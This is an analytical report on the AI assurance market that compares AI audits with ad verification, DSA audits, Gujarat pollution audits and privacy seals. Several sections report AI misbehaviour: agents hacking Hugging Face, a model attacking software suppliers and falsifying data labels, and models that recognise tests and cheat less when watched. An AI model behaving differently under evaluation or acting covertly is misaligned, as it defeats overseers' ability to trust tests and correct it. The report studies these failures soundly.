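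The city's enforcement did little to help. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reports that the responsible city agency examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and staff misdirected three quarters of them.

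Under the DSA, the European Commission names the services that need an audit, and nearly all of them published an audit in 2025. In New York, by contrast, employers had to identify themselves. Few did, and the quality of the auditors made little difference to employers that never hired one.

### Why demand stays weak

Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by several technology companies, examines demand for assurance beyond the largest developers in *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*. The paper concludes that companies buy independent assurance because of regulation, liability or customer expectations, but that none of these is yet a strong enough incentive.

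Wahl (2026), in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, lists the full report's five reasons for limited demand. Many companies don't understand what could go wrong with the AI they use. Those that do often don't know that outside assurance exists. Others are waiting for regulators in different countries to settle on rules. Developers worry about showing their models and documents to outsiders, and many think their own testing teams are good enough. Wahl has an interest in demand growing because he works for Armilla, which insures AI risks. Armilla also took part in the workshop behind the report. He also thinks governments could increase demand by favouring suppliers with independent assurance when they buy AI.

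Low awareness can't be the whole explanation. Partnership on AI expects demand to rise as assurers get better, so a sensible buyer may wait. Assurance is a credence good, and Brown told Fathom that he feels sorry for clients because they "can't really tell who's legitimate". Large companies tend to turn to one of a few well-known providers. If a buyer expects half of all AI audits to be worthless and can't tell which half, it will pay much less even for a good one.

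A company that buys assurance also doesn't know how much legal protection it has bought. If an AI system passes an outside evaluation and then harms someone, it is mostly unclear whether the evaluator, the developer or the company using the system is liable. This uncertainty discourages careful firms from offering assurance opinions and makes those opinions less valuable to clients who want a defence in court.

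### Four levels of audit

"Audit" can describe anything from three weeks of asking a chatbot questions to years of work inside a company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much confidence to place in a report. A level measures the strength of the evidence rather than the safety of the company, so an auditor could conclude with very high confidence that a developer is reckless.

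| Level | Typical length | What the auditor uses | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model; some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | A partial view inside the models; safety records; staff in several departments | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
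| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models, training data and decisions; continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

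The higher levels are meant to keep auditors from examining one product correctly but drawing the wrong conclusion about the whole company. A developer's public chatbot may have excellent safeguards while its engineers use a stronger model with few of them. Or an auditor might test a chatbot in March, before the developer lets the same model send emails and run code in April. The audit report would still be accurate about the version tested, but nobody would have tested the new capabilities.

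In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was already possible and AAL-2 would become possible by the middle of the year. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 possible in 2027 at the earliest, and only with large research investments. They counted METR's earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. In its November review, METR had access closer to AAL-2, including internal data and staff interviews. But that review addressed a single question about the pace of research, while an AAL-2 audit examines safety practices more widely.

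The prices are guesses, as the paper acknowledges, and several of its co-authors work for organisations that would do the audits. Still, the prices suggest that auditing the leading developers will be a small business. If all six companies in the accord bought an AAL-2 audit every year at $1 million each, they would spend $6 million, less than 1% of DoubleVerify's revenue in 2025. Even at $5 million each, the total would be only $30 million, and losing one client would cut the industry's revenue from these audits by a sixth.

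Companies that use AI are a much larger group of possible customers. Fathom puts their spending on AI at $37 billion in 2025. Spending 1% of that on assurance would come to $370 million a year. Commercial firms therefore have more reason to design a product for a bank's customer service agent than for Google's next model.

### Certificates and insurance

The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, created AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks rather than only answer questions. Testers try to make the agent fail, and an agent that meets the standard receives a certificate. The standard is also meant for insurers, which can offer better terms to businesses whose AI has passed an audit.

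In 2026 AIUC and the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, announced a combined offering that pairs AIUC-1 with SOC 2. A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on whether a company's controls protect its systems and its customers' data. A customer would learn little from that report alone about whether an AI agent can be tricked into giving away refunds. Software companies buy SOC 2 reports because corporate customers often ask for one before they sign a contract, so AIUC can sell its certificate through an existing purchasing routine.

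According to Desai, whose firm sells such services, AIUC-1 includes new technical tests every quarter. If a harmful change is equally likely to happen on any day and the next test always catches it, yearly tests find it after six months on average, and quarterly tests after about six and a half weeks. The real benefit is smaller because tests miss some harmful changes, but AI agents change often enough that a yearly certificate quickly goes out of date.

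Armilla and other insurers sell cover for AI directly. Armilla offers liability insurance to companies that use AI and performance warranties to companies that sell it. The liability insurance pays when someone makes a legal claim against the client, while the warranty is a promise about how well the product will work. The warranty is closer to Riskified's guarantee to shops, but a claim would be harder to settle unless the contract defined failure as clearly as a chargeback does.

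Many businesses may already have some cover without knowing it. Wahl notes that most insurance policies are "silent" on AI, meaning they neither include nor exclude it. If a company's chatbot gives a customer disastrous advice, the company and its insurer may dispute whether an old policy applies. Insurers have begun to add explicit terms on AI, and some exclude it altogether. Clear exclusions should increase demand for specialist cover, and therefore for the tests that specialist insurers want.

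Partnership on AI is cautious about how soon insurance will help. Insurers would like to charge less to clients with good assurance, but to set the discount they need to know how much assurance reduces losses. Estimating that requires reliable tests and a history of claims, and AI has little of either. Insurance will also mainly cover legal liability. If a chatbot made thousands of users slightly lonelier but nobody successfully sued, an insurer would have no claim to pay and no financial reason to look for the problem.

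Insurance attached to a certificate improves the testing only if the tester bears some of the loss. A firm that earns fees for issuing certificates while another company pays the claims has less reason to fail a customer than an insurer that pays the claims itself. A buyer comparing certificates should ask who pays when a certified agent causes harm, and how much of the loss falls on the tester.

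## What the cases predict for AI assurance, and where the comparison fails

None of the five trust and safety cases involved a guarantee like Riskified's, under which the checker covers the customer's loss when it approves a fraudulent order.

| Case | Who paid | What the vendor measured | Main failure | Who exposed it | Consequence for the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation for Meta | Meta | Agreement with Meta's reading of its rules | Scores hid shared mistakes; the work injured moderators | Moderators and reporters | Cognizant left; others later lost contracts for other reasons |
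| Brand safety ratings | Advertisers | Share of ads on suitable pages | Vile pages rated very low risk | Adalytics | Few customers left |
| Bot detection | Advertisers | Share of ad views from bots | Known bots labelled human | Adalytics | Shareholder lawsuits against DoubleVerify |
| Shared advertising standards | Advertisers and their agencies | Categories of unsafe content | Agencies allegedly stopped competing on safety | Congressional staff and the FTC | GARM closed; agencies accepted restrictions |
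| DSA audits | The platform | Compliance, often with the platform's own benchmarks | No conclusion on many important duties | Legal scholars | X replaced its harshest auditor |

These cases suggest eight predictions about AI assurance. Much of the early evidence on them comes from METR, a non-profit evaluator, because it publishes the terms it works under.

### A few large buyers will set price, scope and access

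Meta could dictate terms to its moderation vendors because it bought so much of their work, and platforms decide how much DoubleVerify can see. Evaluators of the most advanced AI have very few companies to work with. METR lists five past partners for its risk assessments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

OpenAI had this kind of power when METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI could redact anything non-public and chose the dates in scope, which left out a later compromise of its own infrastructure. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. That is about 8% of the roughly $5 million that METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) asked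 donors for to run each of its main programmes for a year.

METR admits that its dependence on developers affects its work. It worried that a harsh report on the hack would discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and this influenced its judgement calls in editing and redaction. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR let any of the companies drop out without the public knowing. It seldom contested redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by the conclusions of both reports.

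Developers have not dropped METR for criticising them. In May 2026, METR wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low (METR, 2026). METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Three months later, Anthropic gave METR's staff access for eleven weeks. OpenAI twice invited the hacking investigators back after they questioned the data it had given them.

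So r in the earlier formula, the added chance of losing the client, seems low for moderate criticism. The same was true of most DSA audits. But METR had agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, and a finding that threatened a major product launch would be a much harder test.

### Reports will measure agreement with the client's own criteria

Facebook scored moderators by whether its auditors agreed with them, and EY let Meta define "timely". AI developers also write many of their own criteria. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how Anthropic gathers data on a new model, finds it somewhat more capable than the last one and then decides whether it has crossed a risk threshold. He thinks most of these decisions are good but disputes the one on AI speeding up AI research.

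An evaluator can use a client's criteria and still disagree with the client's conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* asked whether AI agents inside the four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly did on a small scale, but that they could not have made such an operation very hard to stop. METR chose this question itself, so the prediction already fails in its case. The prediction may hold better for accounting firms, which could apply their DSA methods to AI assurance. A developer that dislikes METR's approach can hire one of these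 firms instead.

Clients can also make an outside finding less useful when they summarise it. In its September 2026 system card, the document that describes a model's tests and risks, Anthropic wrote that METR's testing "produced findings consistent with this assessment". Readers learn that METR did not contradict Anthropic, but not how thoroughly METR tested.

### Outsiders without contracts will find the failures

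Moderators and reporters exposed the conditions at Cognizant, and Adalytics exposed the bad page ratings. In the Hugging Face case, the victim reported the hack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the incident on 16 July, and OpenAI, a customer, asked the next day whether its data was affected. OpenAI found evidence against its own agents on 20 July, a week after the attack had peaked (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

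Invited assessors have found serious problems too. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated environments. When it was unclear whether the task allowed internet access, the model took malicious actions up to 12% of the time, including attacks on open-source software suppliers. Apollo found that the model falsified data labels in 0.17% of cases in a simulated research task. These findings concern the safety of the product, whereas DSA auditors mostly faulted platforms' notices and paperwork.

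Adalytics could read the code of any open website, but outsiders often can't reach the AI systems that matter most. Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos 5 to the public, so independent testers could not evaluate it. The public version, Fable 5, refused some of their prompts, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* adds that some of Anthropic's headline results depended on internal testing systems and settings that outsiders can't use.

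Outside testers also risk being sued, as Adalytics was. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop where many speakers wanted "safe harbors", meaning legal protection for people who test AI systems. The researcher Deb Raji told the workshop that AI auditors lack protection against retaliation.

Outsiders will probably keep finding the failures that reach the public. The public will learn about failures inside the developers mainly from invited assessors and employees, and only if their contracts let them speak.

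### Public failures will cost vendors little

DoubleVerify kept nearly all its large customers after two embarrassing studies, partly because those customers could not tell whether a competitor was better. Buyers of AI assurance have the same difficulty. No AI assurance firm seems to have had a comparable public failure yet, so there is no direct evidence of whether customers would stay after one.

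AI assurers may have more to lose than companies that sell safety ratings to advertisers. An advertiser buys a rating partly for its own use, but a developer buys an audit largely to convince other people, so it has little use for an auditor that nobody believes. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, collapsed after its audit client Enron, an energy company, was exposed as a fraud. An AI disaster could also do far more damage than an ad on a racist page, and victims would look for someone to sue. The prediction is plausible for small embarrassments but much less so for a disaster.

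### Buyers will automate the work

Meta replaced much of its outside moderation with AI. AI developers are already automating many of their own evaluations, and so are evaluators. After the Hugging Face hack, METR had about 1,300 transcripts to read, most of them extremely long, and left much of the analysis to AI agents that it called "often-unreliable".

Many of those agents presumably ran on OpenAI's models, since OpenAI provided the free credits. Models from the same developer may overlook the same things, much as a moderator and an auditor can both work from an outdated rule.

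Meta needed decisions on posts, which software could supply. But a developer that automates every test in an audit still needs somebody independent to vouch for the results. Automation is therefore a bigger threat to companies that sell hours of testing, such as TaskUs, than to companies that sell opinions on the results.

### Companies with a stake will buy evaluators

Commercial AI evaluators that design a new test for each client could end up like the surviving detection start-ups that Shulruff and colleagues describe. Those start-ups struggled to profit from custom work, and most sold themselves to platforms or later vendors. OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo and its reported interest in Goodfire suggest that AI developers are willing to buy.

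METR and government institutes have no shares to sell, so a developer cannot buy them. It can still hire away their staff, which in a field this small could do almost as much damage as an acquisition. The prediction is strongest for commercial firms with outside investors, who will eventually want a return on their money.

### Shared standards will draw antitrust and political attacks

The FTC challenged the advertising agencies' common policy on news but left their agreement on piracy alone. By analogy, an AI standard on biological weapons or model theft should cause little political trouble, while one on political bias or misinformation could cause a great deal. A standard on emotional dependence on chatbots would probably fall somewhere in between, because people disagree about when an attachment becomes harmful.

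An antitrust case could also arise from how developers choose auditors. If the six companies in the White House accord agreed on a list of acceptable auditors, a firm left off the list could call it a boycott. For now, each company will write its own internal standards, so there is no common policy to challenge. The administration's sponsorship may also protect the companies, at least until the next administration. This prediction has the weakest support of the eight because it is based on a single dispute.

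### Vendors will lobby for rules that require their product

Desai's criticism of the accord and Wahl's advice to governments already point towards rules that would bring their companies business. Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work for evaluators, also recommend at least a limited audit for frontier AI in general, and METR wants periodic outside assessments throughout the industry.

People who think audits are valuable tend to become auditors, so their support for audits is weak evidence about their motives. A rule can also help both an industry and the public. Brundage and colleagues cite the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which American aviation leaders supported because they believed aeroplanes could not reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards. An assurer's support for a rule that would reduce its own business would be better evidence of good faith.

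Each prediction could turn out to be wrong. The following observations, if they came by the end of 2028, would count heavily against them.

| Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Large buyers set the terms | An evaluator's finding delays a major model against the developer's wishes, and the developer renews the same access |
| Reports use the client's criteria | Most published audits under the accord include an important criterion that the auditor chose |
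| Outsiders find the failures | Invited assessors are the first to reveal most serious failures |
| Public failures cost little | An assurance firm loses a third of its clients within a year of a public mistake |
| Buyers automate the work | Developers automate their own testing but also buy more hours from outside testers |
| Companies with a stake buy evaluators | No developer buys a leading commercial evaluator |
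| Shared standards draw attacks | Most developers adopt a standard on political bias, and no government challenges it |
| Vendors lobby for mandates | Leading commercial assurers stay neutral on compulsory audits or oppose them |

### Much vendor work was not assurance

Of the five cases, only the DSA audits are assurance in the strict sense. Meta's moderators carried out Meta's own policy, and advertisers bought measurements. The prediction about clients' criteria therefore deserves more weight than the prediction about automation, which comes from a business that sold labour.

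Buck, who works at Redwood, distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. Testing whether a model can break into a server is an example of the first, and deciding whether all the available facts support a developer's claim of safety is an example of the second. Buck expects outsiders to generate only a small part of the relevant facts when the risks are greatest, and developers to report the rest.

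Ad verification vendors mostly made factual claims, so Adalytics could catch their mistakes using bots it already knew about. Nobody can check a judgement such as "the risk is low" in the same way. In its November review of Anthropic's pace, METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate from one index of benchmark scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR did the analysis. Another competent evaluator could have reached a different answer from the same documents, and the public could not have told which was better. Bad judgement may therefore stay hidden longer in AI assurance than it did in advertising.

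An assessor also has to decide what to assume when a developer withholds evidence. An assessor who makes a best guess gives a company with bad practices a reason to stay silent. But assuming the worst can damage the assessor's credibility. Buck recalls that AI Lab Watch, a project that graded developers, initially marked Google down on security because Google had disclosed little. Some people at Google DeepMind then found the grades less credible.

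### Rare failures and very large harms

A single ad next to a slur does little damage, and bad placements are common enough for outsiders to find. The worst AI failures might be extremely harmful but so rare that they are hard to find by testing.

Apollo's finding on falsified labels illustrates how many test runs it takes to detect a rare failure. If a model falsifies labels in 0.17% of runs, a tester needs about 1,760 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A failure that happens once in a million runs would take about three million runs to detect with the same probability, yet a model that performs ten million tasks a day would fail that way about ten times a day. Even three million runs without a failure would help only if the tests resembled real use.

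Assurance firms also could not offer a guarantee like Riskified's for very large harms. Riskified can repay a shop for a stolen television, but the losses from the failure of a country's power grid would be more than any assurance firm could repay.

### Models that recognise tests

An AI model may behave differently when it detects a test, whereas a racist fan page has the same content whether or not DoubleVerify's software is checking it. Volkswagen's diesel cars also behaved differently under test, as became public in 2015. Their software recognised official emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during them, which researchers uncovered by measuring the exhaust on real roads. Volkswagen's engineers designed the software to do this, but a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

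Anthropic looks for this by examining models' internal activity. In 43% of the automated audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a reviewer judged that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. The figure was 32% to 36% for three earlier models. An auditor would need to know whether those choices became better or worse, and by how much, but Anthropic offered little estimate of either, as cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

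An outside tester, peralice (2026), measured the effect directly in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. In a task designed to tempt a model into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

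An auditor using a test that obvious would have found only about a fifth of Fable 5.2's usual cheating. But peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The comparison used a single environment, and the added line could also have acted as a hint not to cheat.

*SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI models that control robots, found a weaker form of the same pattern. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. This doesn't prove that suspicion made it safer, because the most obviously dangerous tasks may also look the most like tests. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be correct in a simulated evaluation, but guessed that the evaluation "probably wants the pour done" and went ahead with the unsafe pour.

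Models can also recognise a test without changing their behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between recognising a test and behaving differently in models with public weights, though it examined the effect on behaviour in depth in just one model. Forkast describes an Apollo test in which a model tried to game the evaluation but was completely wrong about the evaluation's purpose in about 70% of samples.

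The problem has nevertheless begun to limit what assessors can conclude. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Claude 4.6 mentioned being tested so often that Apollo decided its evaluations could not reliably show whether the model was aligned. Apollo's conclusion was honest, but it left outsiders without the assurance they wanted.

Training can make a clean result even harder to interpret. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work in which OpenAI and Apollo trained models not to scheme. The models covertly misbehaved less often, but they also became more aware of their situation, so they may have improved partly because they noticed they were being tested. The paper recommends narrowing safety claims when a model behaves differently under test. An assurer could then vouch for such a model's behaviour only under the tested conditions.

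Bad behaviour in a test is still worth knowing about, as with GPT-6 Astra's attacks on software suppliers, but clean results have lost value. Auditors will therefore need records of real use. OpenAI now monitors customers' use of Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools. An auditor with access to that monitoring could compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. But OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, so these records may be incomplete too.

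### Evaluators that don't charge developers

Donors and taxpayers already pay for some of the most important AI evaluations, so a developer can cut off those evaluators' access but not their fees. Access also matters less to some groups than to others. Buck says, for example, that Redwood could survive without official relationships with developers.

Developers may also want credible findings, because governments and business customers have reason to doubt what developers say about themselves. Anthropic has sometimes published bad news voluntarily, which suggests that it doesn't want only flattering results. In September 2026, for example, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after recent incidents.

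Partnership on AI found that most companies that use AI have weaker incentives. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), which designed and tried out an assurance method, warns that some organisations may use assurance for "performative compliance", much as Citron and Waldman feared platforms would.

### How much five cases can show

Reporters, senators and researchers pay attention when a vendor fails but rarely investigate one that labels bots correctly, so the public record makes vendors look worse than they are. Many other arrangements may work tolerably well and attract little notice.

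Even without that bias, five cases would be a small sample. If all five showed the same pattern and were a random sample of similar markets, the pattern could still be absent from about 45% of those markets, at the 95% confidence level. The cases also overlap. DoubleVerify and IAS are the main vendors in two of them, Adalytics supplied most of the evidence for both, and Meta appears in the moderation and DSA cases. If they amount to only three independent cases, the pattern could be absent from more than 60% of markets.

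The predictions are more believable when a known incentive explains them. A buyer with few competitors can impose terms on its suppliers in almost any industry, so that prediction would be reasonable even without the Meta example. The prediction about political attacks depends much more on who happened to be running the FTC.

### Financial audits, credit ratings and product tests

For audits of the largest developers, financial auditing may be a better comparison than trust and safety. Financial auditors read confidential records, examine a whole company's controls and sign an opinion for outsiders, which is close to what the White House accord describes. If the comparison holds, AI auditors would depend on legal mandates and keep the same clients for years. They would also face what Brundage and colleagues call an "expectations gap", which in accounting means that the public thinks a clean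 audit rules out fraud while auditors promise much less.

Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and the German payments company Wirecard as warnings about auditors that depend on a few large clients. Frontier AI has so few developers that its auditors could hardly avoid such dependence. They would also lack some of the advantages of accountants, who can, for example, ask a bank to confirm a client's balance. No third party can confirm that a model is aligned.

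Credit ratings are a closer match for rare, large losses. A rating agency estimates the chance that a borrower will default, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed together. The largest agencies survived, unlike Arthur Andersen, and still dominate the market. If AI assurance follows this path, assessors will be generous during a boom, their errors will become apparent all at once, and customers will keep using the same firms. Investors can at least compare ratings with thousands of past defaults, whereas AI assessors would have very few catastrophes to learn from.

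Product testing is a good comparison for the certificates that companies buy for AI agents. Brundage and colleagues cite Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, as evidence that manufacturers will pay for certification voluntarily if customers avoid products without it. This comparison suggests a healthier market than the trust and safety record does, at least where corporate customers insist on a certificate and the tests are easy to repeat. But unlike a household appliance, an AI agent may recognise that it is being tested, and it may change after someone buys it.

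Product safety also suggests that one failure could hurt the whole industry. After the 2008 Chinese milk scandal, distrust spread to other companies and lasted for years. A careless AI tester could likewise drive customers away from careful ones, which would give testers a reason to police one another. Ad verification vendors never seemed to have such a reason.

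## Ways to make paid auditors more accurate, and the evidence for each

In the softening model from the first section, an auditor gains by toning down a bad finding when r × V (the added chance of losing the client, times that client's value) is greater than q × L (the chance of exposure, times the resulting loss). Each remedy works by changing at least one of these terms, and the best evidence that such changes affect accuracy comes from factories in western India.

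### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to commission a yearly audit. Under the original system the factory chose and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution and reported to the state's pollution control board. The rules looked strict. Each four-person audit team needed relevant degrees and had to be recertified every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The board could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

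The board, the auditors and the factories all thought the reports were unreliable, and they seem to have been right. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system in 2009 and 2010 (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly moved 233 of the 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

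| Change | How it worked | Term affected |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The researchers picked each plant's auditor, and the plant had to accept | r falls, because the plant can't replace a strict auditor |
| Central payment | A common fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant | r falls, and the fee covers the cost of real measurements |
| Re-checks | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings without warning | q rises |
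| Accuracy bonus, second year only | The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000 | L rises |

The researchers also had the colleges re-check some plants under the old system. Auditors there reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors had put 73% of their readings just under the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

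The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the whole improvement can't be explained by better auditors joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted less than plants in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The size of the effect also depends on a few very dirty plants in the old system, since capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it.

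The board's penalties probably explain why only the dirtiest plants responded. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but less than 10% of the time when the excess was under 50%.

### Why nobody knows which part worked

Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues judged their sample too small to test the parts separately, and expected the parts to depend on one another. With re-checks alone, auditors would still have a reason to seek a reputation for leniency, since plants would still choose whom to hire. Auditors who were only paid more could keep the money and go on inventing readings.

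When the bonus began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to its earlier trend. But the bonus started for everyone at once, so other changes that year could have contributed. Some auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the old system after a college had recently re-checked one of those plants. The researchers call this evidence tentative, but it suggests that a higher q has some effect by itself.

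A government that copied only the re-checks, because they were the cheapest part, would therefore have no good reason to expect false reports to fall by 80%.

### Random assignment with six clients

Since 2015, Gujarat has used software to randomly assign auditors across the state, and factories have paid a fixed cost, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network that worked on the experiment. India's national audit rules of August 2025 also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear authority and weak transparency could undermine the rules. The original experiment measured results for only two years, and its researchers acknowledged that the re-checkers might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

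Random assignment would lower r in AI assurance too, because a developer could no longer replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one. But Gujarat had 42 audit firms and hundreds of plants, while the White House accord covers six companies. If three firms shared six yearly audits and an inspector repeated a random 20% of them, each firm would have an audit repeated only about once every two and a half years. Repeating a fifth of the individual tests within every audit would make more sense.

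AI evaluators also specialise. Assigning a biosecurity group to study whether a model deceives its developer would waste its expertise, so a random draw would have to be limited to firms qualified for the question, of which there may be only one or two. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which seems right for audits of AI developers.

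Two other differences matter more than the number of firms. First, a college in Gujarat could measure the same chimney a few days after the auditor, but two competent assessors can disagree about whether a model's risk is low. Re-checks would therefore work better on facts, such as whether a safety monitor was running, than on overall conclusions. Second, Gujarat's plants cleaned up because the board could punish them, whereas a developer that breaks its promises under the accord faces no penalty. More accurate audits might change its behaviour much less as a result.

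### Website seals and adverse selection

Gujarat's audits were compulsory, but many AI certificates are voluntary. This adds the problem of adverse selection, in which the worst candidates are the keenest to get certified.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 companies are careful and 100 are careless. Customers already trust most of the careful companies, so only 10% of those apply for a certificate. The careless ones have more trouble winning trust, so 40% of them apply. The certifier has 90 careful applicants and 40 careless ones. If it passes all the careful applicants and 80% of the careless ones, 32 of its 122 certified companies (26%) are careless. Among the companies without a certificate, under 8% are careless.

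The certifier in this example catches some careless companies, but not enough to offset the fact that they are more likely to apply. It would have to reject more than three quarters of the careless applicants before its certificate became a good sign.

*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) found this pattern among websites. TRUSTe sold privacy seals for up to $7,999 a year to members including Microsoft and eBay. Edelman compared its members with other popular sites using data from a company called SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software signed up to websites with single-use email addresses, counted the junk mail that followed, and scanned downloads for spyware.

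| Certifier | Popular sites certified | Untrustworthy among certified | Untrustworthy among uncertified |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 (5.4%) | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine | 287 | 3 (1.0%) | 2.5% |

TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments. BBBOnLine, a rival run by the Better Business Bureau, checked applicants in more detail and required them to be members of a local branch. BBBOnLine's better result could be luck, since a random group of 287 sites would include three or fewer bad ones about 7% of the time. Its checks were also slow, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

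Edelman suggests that customers are slow to learn that a seal is useless, so a certifier can benefit for years from the reputation of its first members. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by his measure, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. However, he judged the earlier members by their later behaviour, so this trend is less certain than the comparison in the table.

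TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. This shows that TRUSTe did some screening, but not that it screened out the right sites. A fairer objection is that SiteAdvisor's tests didn't match TRUSTe's rules, which allowed a site to send a lot of email. Edelman answered that users took the seal as a sign of general good conduct, regardless of TRUSTe's rules. Another caveat is that Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

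In 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 promised annual reviews between 2006 and early 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000, and its chief executive called the problems isolated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, TRUSTe said in its defence that it had missed fewer than 10% of its reviews. In March 2015 the FTC approved a final order that bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process (FTC, 2015). The case concerned skipped checks, so it doesn't confirm Edelman's finding that the seals went to worse sites.

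Certificates for AI agents could avoid adverse selection if large customers required one from every supplier, because both careful and careless companies would then apply. A certificate that mainly helps little-known suppliers look respectable risks adverse selection, as TRUSTe's seal did.

### Accreditation, conflict rules and professional standards

If customers can't judge auditors, an accrediting body could do it for them. Accreditation raises L, because an auditor that loses it loses all its clients at once. In 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, examined whether AI assurance needs professional standards like those that govern accountants. Such standards could also reduce honest mistakes, which the softening model leaves out.

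Gujarat's old system is discouraging evidence because it already had auditor qualifications, regular certification, rotation and the threat of expulsion. The threat meant little because the board distrusted the audits so much that it barely reviewed them. The evidence from advertising is also discouraging, though less so, since the Media Rating Council's accreditation didn't cover the failures that Adalytics found.

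California has gone furthest in the United States. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a category of state-approved AI auditors called independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. The text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for approval. The agency must consider applicants' expertise and conflicts of interest, and develop a procedure for removing auditors who, for example, misrepresent something important in a report.

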